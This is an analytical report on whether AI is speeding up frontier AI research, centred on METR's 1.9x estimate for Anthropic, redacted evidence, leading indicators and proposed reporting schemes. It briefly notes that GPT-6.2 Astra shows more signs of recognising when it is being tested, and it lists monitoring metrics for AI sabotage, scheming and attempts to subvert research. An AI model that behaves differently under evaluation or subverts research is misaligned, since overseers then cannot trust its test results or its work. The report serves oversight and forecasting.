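The data thezvi lists covered all three kinds of indicator. METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks. It had counts of lines of code, spending on AI agents, surveys of how much staff thought AI helped them, and documents on research that AI had done by itself. It also had figures on training compute, staff numbers and the efficiency of algorithms, which it needed to check other explanations for a faster pace. It interviewed about 15 key staff, but the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics.

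Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. It therefore worked largely from numbers Anthropic had produced. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believes are the best informed people there on measuring acceleration, collected data for it, ran analyses and gave feedback. Their help must have saved a lot of time, but METR may also have picked up some of Anthropic's assumptions.

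METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence and the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

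ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He wrote that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are plausible, and an outsider can't tell which explains a particular redaction.

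The best reason to trust the hidden evidence is that it changed people's minds. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power. After seeing the internal data, most of the staff on the project came to believe the pace had about doubled, though the team still disagreed.

### From test scores to 1.9x

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compares how fast the index has risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before:

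**acceleration = index points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ index points gained per year before October 2025**

The ratio was 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5x to 2.8x. Scripps News quotes METR's simpler statement of this result, that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7x, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the company's report on the model's abilities and risks). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that METR's figure includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Because those models are the newest, their scores are at the far end of the trend line, where each score affects the slope most.

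A small gap is enough to explain the difference. Suppose, for illustration, that the index used to rise 15 points a year and that the public models gained 21 points in the ten months to August 2026. That is about 25 points a year, or 1.7 times the earlier rate. If an unreleased model from October scores 28.5 points above the starting level, the gain over the full year is 1.9 times the earlier rate, although that model is only about three points above the public models' trend.

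The ratio also depends on how METR dated the models. Charts usually date public models by their release, but an unreleased model has no release date. If METR dated the October model by the end of its training and the public ones by their release, recent progress would look faster than it was. In the example, dating the October model two months later, to a hypothetical release, cuts the ratio from 1.9x to about 1.6x.

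The confidence interval covers chance variation in the scores under one method of analysis. According to Lorica, other methods gave estimates from 1.1x, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9x. METR's overall judgement, which also draws on the redacted evidence, was about 2x, and it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

METR gives several reasons why the true figure could be lower than 1.9x. Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. If the normal pace was 20% faster than the one METR measured, the figure falls to about 1.6x. It also falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make its acceleration smaller than it looks. It also reports that Anthropic's models may be less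 tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the 1.4x may be the misleading figure.

The index also consists of well-specified tasks. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the journalists Chan and Huamani describe these as tasks that software or a language model can grade, unlike "messy" ones. Progress on messy tasks may have sped up less. But METR notes that the index has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world impact, and that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

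### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. Its interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but staff would give much the same answers if the effect were smaller and they overestimated it. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, notes that research methods, data and the organisation of the work may all have changed at the same time. Computing power for experiments is another possible cause, as Tadepalli argued.

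The pace picked up around October 2025, but METR thinks AI's share of the speedup was smaller then. AI became the main cause at some point in the following year. A usage measure that rose in the spring of 2026 would have come after the pace picked up, but possibly before AI became the main cause.

METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

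### When each signal moved

| Signal or report | When it moved | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | Rose during 2025, to 2.5x the old level in the last quarter | June 2026 |
| Pace of progress on Anthropic's index | From October 2025, in hindsight | 5 November 2026 (1.9x), after the lower figure in the Haiku 5.5 card |
| Anthropic's AI research tests close to saturation | By about November 2025 | At once, in a system card |
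| Risk report finding a very low risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | February 2026; METR criticised its evidence on 8 May |
| Claude's share of merged code | From low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | June 2026 |
| AI's speed-up of research in the August risk report | Just under 2x, for models as of 15 July | August 2026, as less than 2x; the private estimate on 5 November |
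| Share of AI research that Claude leads | From under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026 | September 2026 |
| Speed-up in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5x by September 2026 | 22 September 2026 |
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity | About 12x in October 2026 | 5 November 2026 |

Capability tests moved first. *wunan's shortform* quotes a thread about an Anthropic system card, probably the one for Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. According to the card, all of the company's tests of AI research skill were close to saturation. In February 2026, Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research, so the tests were close to saturation at least three months before Claude's share reached 1%.

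The commentator in that thread was right that the tests provided very little evidence against an imminent and dramatic acceleration. Saturated tests are a weak warning because they show that a company's models have passed the difficulty its testers planned for, but not by how much, or when research will speed up.

Harder tests gave more information. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Claude Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. It also calculates that the model's gain on the capability index in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6 equals about 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would raise it from about 12 hours to 87. METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

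More than eight months of progress in two months is a pace of over 4x, at least twice METR's estimate for the whole year. An unusually strong model can be far above the trend, and the next may be closer to it. A regulator who extrapolated from Mythos Preview alone would have expected a much larger acceleration than METR found.

Code output began rising at about the same time as the test scores. It kept rising after the tests had saturated, reaching 5.8 times its old level in the first quarter of 2026, which made it the more useful signal in the first half of that year.

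An alarm set at five times the old code output would have gone off in the first quarter of 2026, about four months before mid-July, when Anthropic privately estimated that AI was speeding up its research by just under 2x. But Anthropic didn't publish the output figures until June, so an outsider would have had about a month's warning. The threshold of five was also chosen with hindsight, since nobody knew in 2025 how much acceleration would accompany a given increase in code.

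The share of research that Claude leads was the last usage measure to move. It rose between February and August 2026, while AI was becoming the main cause of the faster pace of research, so it probably gave little warning of that change. It could still be an early sign of full automation, which would require a much higher share.

### The February report and the staff surveys

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. In May, METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

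Besides the small sample and coarse questions, METR criticised Anthropic's framing of the survey. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, which METR listed as a significant issue, though it wouldn't matter in a survey of thousands. METR recommended a larger sample, better framing and more detailed answer options.

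METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons that weren't in the report. Its own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them since its release. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

The lack of such reports is reassuring about Claude Opus 4.6, but this evidence is available only after a model has been in use for some time, which is why METR asked for "more leading indicators". Anthropic had better ones internally. In the quarter when it published the report, its engineers were merging 5.8 times as much code as before AI, and the index had been rising faster since October. The report assessed whether AI could automate research completely, and the answer to that can be no while a company's research is speeding up.

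The review process was also slower than model development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the report, but neither version of the review applies to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that model in April, before METR published its criticism, and it was much stronger than the model whose case METR criticized.

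Anthropic's staff have since reported ever larger gains. The system card that wunan's thread discussed gave a median of 2x and a mean of over 3x among heavy users. We can check the later figures with the exponent of 0.55 that Greenblatt uses for labour, which gives the pace of research at fixed computing power:

| Date and model | Productivity gain reported by staff | Pace of research this implies | Published assessment |
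|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026, Mythos Preview | 4x | 2.1x | Anthropic: "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI |
| Mid-2026, Mythos 5 | about 6x | 2.7x | Anthropic in August: less than 2x |
| October 2026, unreleased model | about 12x | 3.9x | METR: about 2x overall |

The reports were too high each time, unless labour matters less for the pace than Greenblatt assumes. Infobae writes that METR called the latest figure very weak evidence. The staff answered informal Slack polls without much effort. A gain for individuals also isn't the same as a speed-up of the whole company.

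Timing also explains part of the gap, since the newest model is too recent for its effect on research to show up in benchmark scores. If staff were right about that model, the index would start to show its effect in 2027. But the earlier reports don't support this explanation well. The 4x gain that staff estimated in April implies a 2.1x pace, which is higher than what METR attributes to AI six months later.

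Even unreliable surveys might be useful for tracking a trend. If the same people answered the same questions each time and overestimated by a constant factor, a tripling of their answers would still mean that something had changed. Anthropic's figures don't meet these conditions, because some come from heavy users and others from informal polls.

### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Anthropic's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" amounts to two years of progress in one, and METR's benchmark result of 1.9x is close enough that the exact wording matters.

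The dispute began with the August risk report, which Anthropic wrote in a public and a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

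METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

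In its public wording, Anthropic presented an uncertain estimate as a definite no. If the best estimate is 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true value is above 2 is about 46%. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but not to zero. A reader of the public version couldn't have known that the company was so close to its own threshold.

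Later estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5x in the Claude Opus 5.5 card to 1.7x in the Haiku 5.5 card and 1.9x from METR, all within about six weeks. Most of this rise comes from how the companies reported the numbers. The Opus figure is a lower bound, the Haiku figure leaves out unreleased models, and Anthropic's private estimate had been just under 2x since the summer.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, whose colleagues did the investigation, wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, based on her reading of their report and Anthropic's policy. thezvi quotes her and agrees that progress has accelerated by about 2x. In a separate, more cautious review, METR found it "plausible" that the mid-July models had crossed the threshold.

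Whether she is right depends on the baseline for the doubling. The policy compares the actual pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. METR guesses that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. If that is right and the causes add, a total pace of 2x means Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2x without AI, so AI's multiple is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7x. If the causes multiply, AI's multiple is 2 to the power of 0.8, also about 1.7x.

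| Total pace compared with the old rate | AI's multiple if causes add | AI's multiple if causes multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 2x | 1.7x | 1.7x |
| 3x | 2.1x | 2.4x |

On METR's central estimates, AI hadn't quite doubled the pace by October. Doubling it would require a total of about 2.4x to 2.7x, which is within the range METR considers possible. The policy also requires the pace to be twice the *fastest* that Anthropic has seen without AI over at least three model generations. METR's baseline is an average from March 2024 to October 2025, so a faster stretch during or before that period would make the test harder to pass.

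Cotra's reading is easier to defend under the policy's other wording, which also counts a doubling that Anthropic *expects*. METR saw no clear bottleneck, the newest models had barely begun to affect research, and McCandlish himself noted METR's view that the pace could by default accelerate further. A company in that position could reasonably expect AI to double its pace within months. It would then cross the threshold before the doubling appeared in any benchmark, so the threshold would serve its purpose as an early warning.

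McCandlish wrote on 5 November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was hard to say how much. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's own analysis of its pace, including where it stands against its policy. To settle the dispute, that analysis would have to give the baseline, the share of the speed-up due to AI, and the pace the company expects over the next few months. Giving only a yes or no would repeat the problem with the August report.

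### Would the signals move in the same order elsewhere?

Anthropic's record alone disproves the claim that AI must lead most of the research before progress speeds up, because the pace there roughly doubled when Claude led only about a quarter of it. A trigger set at Claude leading 50% of the research would have missed the doubling. The record also shows that a company can run out of useful tests well before AI becomes the main cause of its acceleration.

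The order at Anthropic doesn't show that tests and code output usually move first, or by how much. Anthropic makes one of the leading coding agents, and its engineers could use it from the start. Code output may rise later at a company whose staff adopt such tools more slowly or whose researchers spend less of their time on code. The order is also uncertain for signals that moved within a few months of each other, because we have only quarterly figures for code and two published values of the index.

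It is also impossible to observe how Anthropic's research would have gone without AI. A company catching up after falling behind could show a similar steepening for other reasons, and the lower ratio for all developers is consistent with this. METR's access to staff and training data let it rule out some other explanations, but only a comparison with other companies could show how much of the change was specific to Anthropic.

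Extrapolating from one company is risky for the same reason. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extended Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His forecast relies on a curve through very few points and assumes that AI will take over the harder parts of research as quickly as it took over the easier ones. Forecasts have also been too low. Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

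Anthropic also chose which of its figures to publish, and when, while preparing for its initial public offering. METR's report partly corrects for this selection, but it covers only Anthropic. OpenAI has usage figures but no outside estimate of its pace of progress. If METR did the same work there, using unreleased models and the same definition of AI-led research, it could check whether usage at OpenAI rose before the pace of progress did.

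## Could outsiders have seen the acceleration?

People outside Anthropic could follow public benchmark scores, count the discoveries people make with AI and read company announcements. Until November 2026, this wasn't enough to see that Anthropic's pace had about doubled. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate AI research, changed its forecasts five days after METR's report came out. The blogger therandomarchivist writes in *2027* that all six of its researchers now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, and that they changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's findings. These researchers study public data closely, and they would have had little reason to change their forecasts if that data had already shown the doubling.

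The closest outside estimate came from a usage measure. Kwa used one number Anthropic had published, the eightfold rise in merged code, and his central estimate was that coding agents made each researcher 2.5 times as productive. With the labour exponent of 0.55, that speeds up research by about 1.7x, the same multiple that METR's figures imply for AI in October. The match is probably partly luck, since Kwa's estimate is for the second quarter.

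A reader of Kwa's note offered a check on the eightfold figure. If researchers spent half their time on work other than coding, and every result needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the other work wasn't a strict bottleneck or that much of the extra code wasn't needed.

### What the public index showed

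The Epoch Capabilities Index is the public counterpart of the index METR used at Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. An Epoch AI data insight from September 2026, with data through September 1, estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. An outsider would have seen one acceleration, in 2024, followed by two years of steady progress.

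Picking the right models could produce an apparent second step, but three scores are too few to establish one. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is about 11.5 points a year over the first interval and about 16 over the second, or nearly 1.4 times as fast. The difference between the two rates is only about 4 points a year, and its standard error is about 6 if each score is typically 2 points away from the trend.

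In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI searched more carefully for a change of pace in four metrics: the index, METR's time horizon, a composite of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML. WeirdML is a coding benchmark in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch fitted eight curves to the earlier scores and compared how well each predicted the next six months.

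On every metric except WeirdML, two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other bending curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a growth rate. A single straight line fitted WeirdML best. Epoch suggests that companies may not have trained their models for such a restricted setting. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

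The study couldn't have settled whether progress sped up again in October 2025. Only six months had passed, and the fits that allowed an abrupt change of slope allowed just one, which came with the arrival of reasoning models. The study also shows how slowly public evidence accumulates, since Epoch was still testing in April 2026 whether reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, had changed the trend.

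The steady public index and the steeper trend at Anthropic could both be accurate, because the public index follows the best model from any company. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's index and that the two companies' newest models are about level. He thinks there is at least some chance that Anthropic's trend steepened only because the company was catching up.

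Catching up to the frontier probably explains some of the 1.9x but not most of it. If the frontier gains 15 points a year, a company that starts 5 points behind and draws level within a year gains 20 points, or 1.3 times the frontier's pace. To reach 1.9x this way, it would have to start about 13.5 points behind, which is almost a year of progress. Anthropic was unlikely to have been that far behind in late 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon than GPT-5.

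### How long a change of pace takes to confirm

Suppose that the best models used to gain 15 points a year and now gain 30, that a new model appears every two months, and that an analyst knows both the old trend and the date of the change. The first new model should score 2.5 points above the old trend, the second 5 points and the third 7.5. Noise is the distance by which a model typically misses the trend for its date, because of errors in testing or because some models are simply unusually good or bad. The strength of the evidence is then:

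**number of standard errors = extra slope × √(sum of squared times since the change) ÷ noise**

The extra slope is 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. After four months the analyst has two models, at two and four months, and the square root of the sum of squares, 4 + 16, is about 4.5. With noise of 2 points, the change is 1.25 × 4.5 ÷ 2, or about 2.8 standard errors, which passes the usual threshold of two. With noise of 4 points, it is only 1.4 standard errors, but a third model at six months raises it to 2.3.

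Real outsiders have a harder task than the analyst in this example because they don't know when the change happened. They may have to fit a new line to the recent models without assuming where it branched from the old one. The change may also be smaller than a doubling. METR's estimate fell to 1.4x when it included all developers, which in this example would mean a rise from 15 to 21 points a year.

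| Situation | Delay with noise of 2 points | Delay with noise of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Pace doubles, date known | 4 months | 6 months |
| Pace doubles, new line fitted without a known date | 8 months | about 10 months |
| Pace rises 1.4x, date known | 8 months | 12 months |

An acceleration that began in October 2025 would therefore have become visible between about June and October 2026 in the harder cases. These dates are optimistic because the table assumes the analyst knows the old slope exactly. An analyst who checks after every release will also sometimes see a change that isn't there. With a one-sided threshold of two standard errors, ten independent checks would produce at least one false alarm about 20% of the time. The checks share most of their data, so the true rate is lower, but a careful analyst would still set a higher threshold and wait longer.

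Unreleased models add further delay. If companies always release a model two months after finishing it, outsiders see everything two months late. If the interval grows, the public trend also looks flatter than the real one. Some models are never released. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, and according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), its replacement came nearly two months later. In the easiest case in the table, if the second model were never released, the alarm would come after six months instead of four.

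Companies can check for acceleration sooner than outsiders can. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gave outsiders a summary of the evidence, but METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

### Discoveries as an outside check

If AI makes research faster, the world should see more discoveries. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, looked for an increase in public records, taking January 2026 as the date from which AI's effects might be visible. This approach covers every way AI could help, whether it works alone or assists people, and doesn't depend on any company's cooperation.

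| Record | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws reported in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Security flaws reported by Microsoft | 1,243 in 2025 | 1,927 by 11 August |
| New combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
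| Strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | No sign of acceleration |

Reports of security flaws rose sharply, but reports are easier to produce than serious discoveries. Reports of more severe flaws accelerated less, and the lists of flaws that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly. The security firm VulnCheck counted 45% more reported flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more exploited ones. It warned that attackers may exploit a flaw months or years after it is reported. It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the rise. At Microsoft, only 1.3% of the 2026 flaws carried any mark of AI involvement.

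METR found likely acceleration in mathematics but no good way to measure it. In 2026, people using AI resolved three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, to which a mathematician working with Claude found a counterexample. That is a small number, and the rate of solutions to Paul Erdős's problems, the largest list METR examined, had already risen in 2024 for reasons METR couldn't explain.

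Records of algorithmic progress matter most here because better algorithms are a large part of AI progress, and METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven it examined. One was the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, but METR could attribute only five contributions to AI, and these made up a fairly small share of the progress. Progress sped up after September 2025, close to when Anthropic's own index steepened. METR thinks it conceivable that contributors were using AI without saying so, but progress had also slowed for a while earlier that year.

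METR called the flat record "somewhat of a puzzle", since researchers had reported in January that a simple model could improve on the best known results in five optimisation problems for very little money. One possible explanation it gave is that AI companies make such discoveries and don't disclose them. The companies also have better tools than the public. Anthropic limits how much Claude Fable 5 helps with requests aimed at developing frontier language models, according to the model's system card, so outsiders who compete in public speedruns may be using weaker assistants than the company's own staff.

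METR's report on Anthropic makes the secrecy explanation more likely, because the company was speeding up while the public records stayed flat. The report doesn't prove that explanation, since Anthropic could have sped up through better training data or larger experiments, neither of which would show up in a speedrun. METR also had AI agents collect and analyse the data, and expects some mistakes remain.

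Public tests of research skill gave mixed signals. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), Epoch AI answered no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Research can double in speed long before AI automates it, so this answer was compatible with what was happening at Anthropic. Another benchmark, TasteVal, tests whether models can judge which experiments are worth running. therandomarchivist reports that performance on one TasteVal measure recently doubled about every three months. On a stricter measure, the quality of the final result at a fixed budget, doubling took 14.6 months, almost five times as long. An outsider could have used either figure to judge how fast models were improving.

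Revenue is another public series, and it has grown faster. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in early 2026. But he also noted that OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic 10x, and that total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises. Suppose one company earns 4 units and grows 3.5x a year while another earns 1 unit and grows 10x. Their combined revenue grows 4.8x in the first year and 6.2x in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

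### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 mostly concerned use. In July, it first disclosed the hundredfold rise in the share of research computing power used by its internal agents. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. Then, on 6 September, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, each of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

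According to therandomarchivist, the post also reported 3.1 agent-workdays of running time for every human workday in August. Running time doesn't measure how much the agents got done, so this figure is equally consistent with a small speed-up and a doubling. If an agent gets a tenth as much done in a workday as a person, the agents add 31% to OpenAI's research labour, and with the exponent of 0.55 used earlier, the pace at fixed computing power rises by only about 1.2x. If an agent gets as much done as a person, labour grows 4.1-fold and the pace rises about 2.2x.

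People also had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that success on real research tasks has stayed flat. If he is right, the company has been running many more agents, but they have not become more reliable at research.

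Success rates can stay flat while models improve, because staff may give better models harder work. On METR's curve, the success rate doesn't change if task length and the model's horizon both double. Help from people can also hide progress, since a task that needed five corrections in the spring and one in the autumn counts as a success both times. OpenAI could settle this by rerunning a fixed sample of its old tasks on each new model and counting the interventions.

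Naam's objection still matters for anyone outside the company. OpenAI published evidence that it uses AI more and claimed that this amounts to an intern, but it published no figure showing that its models are improving faster as a result.

A capability signal followed on November 17, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets its "High" threshold for self-improvement, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) also reports. To meet that threshold, a model must help researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Sol doesn't meet it, and neither did any of the three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card from earlier in the year.

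The rating rests on tests of what the model can do. OpenAI files the evidence under "Evaluations used to assess High AI Self-Improvement capabilities", and thezvi reproduces the card's description of five of them:

- finding out why past OpenAI experiments failed, from their code and logs
- writing a small program that runs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version
- cutting the time needed to train a small language model, based on nanoGPT
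- improving an already trained model on a given task within a fixed budget, in a lighter version of PostTrainBench
- training a model on data from machine learning competitions

therandomarchivist reports that, on the nanoGPT test, Astra cut training time by 42.87% on average and Sol by 14.59%, making training 1.75 and 1.17 times as fast. thezvi considers this a huge jump. The result is hard to reconcile with the public nanoGPT record, to which AI had contributed little by August, but a test that starts from an ordinary baseline leaves far more room for improvement than a competition that starts from the current best.

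Outsiders could build rough copies of the last three tests from public versions, but they can't repeat the first two, which need OpenAI's failed experiments and its chips. thezvi doubts that the five tests give a complete picture, though he thinks they are good enough when combined with experience from internal use. He also reports that Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of noticing when it is being tested, so its scores are less reliable evidence of how it behaves at work. He thinks OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index has too few data points to show whether Astra is on the trend or above it.

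Google gave outsiders even less information. On 14 October its co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models. On 28 October Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases, and that he expected more acceleration over the next twelve months. Both statements come from therandomarchivist's account. Pichai was describing the kind of event that the first level of Google's framework covers, where the use of AI substantially accelerates AI progress. Without a number, outsiders can't tell whether the acceleration is substantial. He was also speaking on an earnings call, where executives have good reason to sound confident about future speed.

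### Did the signals move in the same order?

At Anthropic, research tests were close to saturation months before AI led much of the work. Going by the dates of OpenAI's announcements, the order there was the reverse:

| Date in 2026 | Disclosure by OpenAI | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|
| July | Share of research computing power for internal agents up 100-fold in six months | Usage |
| September | Models help to supervise the training of GPT-6 Astra | Usage |
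| September | "Automated research intern", with 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in August | Usage, with a claim about skill |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra rated "High" for self-improvement | Capability |

Announcement dates are a poor guide to when the signals moved. OpenAI's wording covers only released models, so an internal model, possibly the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra, may have met the threshold earlier. The rating is also yes-or-no, and scores on the underlying tests must have been rising for some time before Astra passed. If OpenAI published those scores for every model since 2025, the order might match Anthropic's after all.

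The third kind of signal, the pace of progress, is missing for OpenAI, which has published no estimate of its own acceleration that METR or anyone else has checked. Its public scores for late 2026 will also be hard to interpret. Bloomberg reports that the company briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Such a pause temporarily flattens the trend, regardless of how AI is affecting the speed of research.

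Only someone with access to several companies can compare them properly. METR has piloted frontier risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its *Featured Research* list dates the *Frontier Risk Report* for February and March 2026 to 19 May, seven weeks after the period ended. A two-month window can show only where each signal stood at the time. In February Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research, and most of the rise in AI-led work there came after the window. The same may be true of OpenAI and Google. METR would need at least one more report, with the same measures at each company, before it could say which signal moved first.

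## Which early-warning systems have been proposed?

Between April 2025 and November 2026, researchers, think tanks, lawmakers and government bodies proposed about ten schemes for tracking AI research automation. The schemes largely agree on what companies should measure and that people outside the companies should see the results. Hardly any sets a numerical threshold at which someone has to act.

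### GovAI's fourteen metrics

The most detailed proposal is *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which Chan and colleagues, most of them from the research organisation GovAI, published in March 2026. It sorts 14 metrics into four groups by how a company would collect them. Experimental metrics come from tests, survey metrics from asking staff, operational metrics from monitoring research as it happens, and organisational metrics from records of staff, spending and permissions. The last column shows how sensitive the researchers think the results would be.

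| Group | What the company would record | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Scores on tests of AI research skill | Low |
| Experimental | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Share of staged sabotage attempts that its safeguards catch | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Tests of whether models cheat, scheme or sabotage | Low to moderate |
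| Experimental | Yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score | Low to moderate |
| Survey | Staff's use of AI and their estimates of the gain | Low |
| Survey | AI's part in major decisions, such as launching a training run | High |
| Operational | How researchers divide their time | Low to moderate |
| Operational | Defects in AI-generated work, and when someone found them | Moderate to high |
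| Operational | Incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | Division of computing power between activities | High |
| Organisational | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Moderate |
| Organisational | Actions that AI systems may take without human approval | Moderate to high |

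Tests and staff surveys are the easiest to share, but tests stop showing progress once models score near the top, and staff overestimate how much AI helps them. Figures showing how much work a company has actually handed over to AI are mostly more sensitive. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to set up confidential reporting, and suggest starting with four metrics: AI's role in major decisions, subversion incidents, how computing power is allocated, and computing costs as a share of spending.

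They add that governments could collect these as industry-wide totals, which would protect each company's secrets but could also hide a sharp rise at one company. Suppose five companies of equal size each use 10% of their computing power for internal AI agents, and one of them doubles its share to 20%. The industry figure rises only from 10% to 12%.

The researchers treat tests of research skill as leading indicators of whether AI could automate research. They admit that many of their other metrics are lagging because they measure automation that has already happened, so there may be much less time to intervene once those metrics look worrying. But they say test scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is.

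The researchers suggest reading the metrics together. Computing costs may take up more of a company's research budget because AI agents have taken over work, but also because training runs got bigger or chips got more expensive. The division of computing power helps tell these causes apart, since only the first necessarily increases the computing power used by internal agents. That increase could also be a side effect of growth, so the researchers suggest comparing it with the computing power that serves customers.

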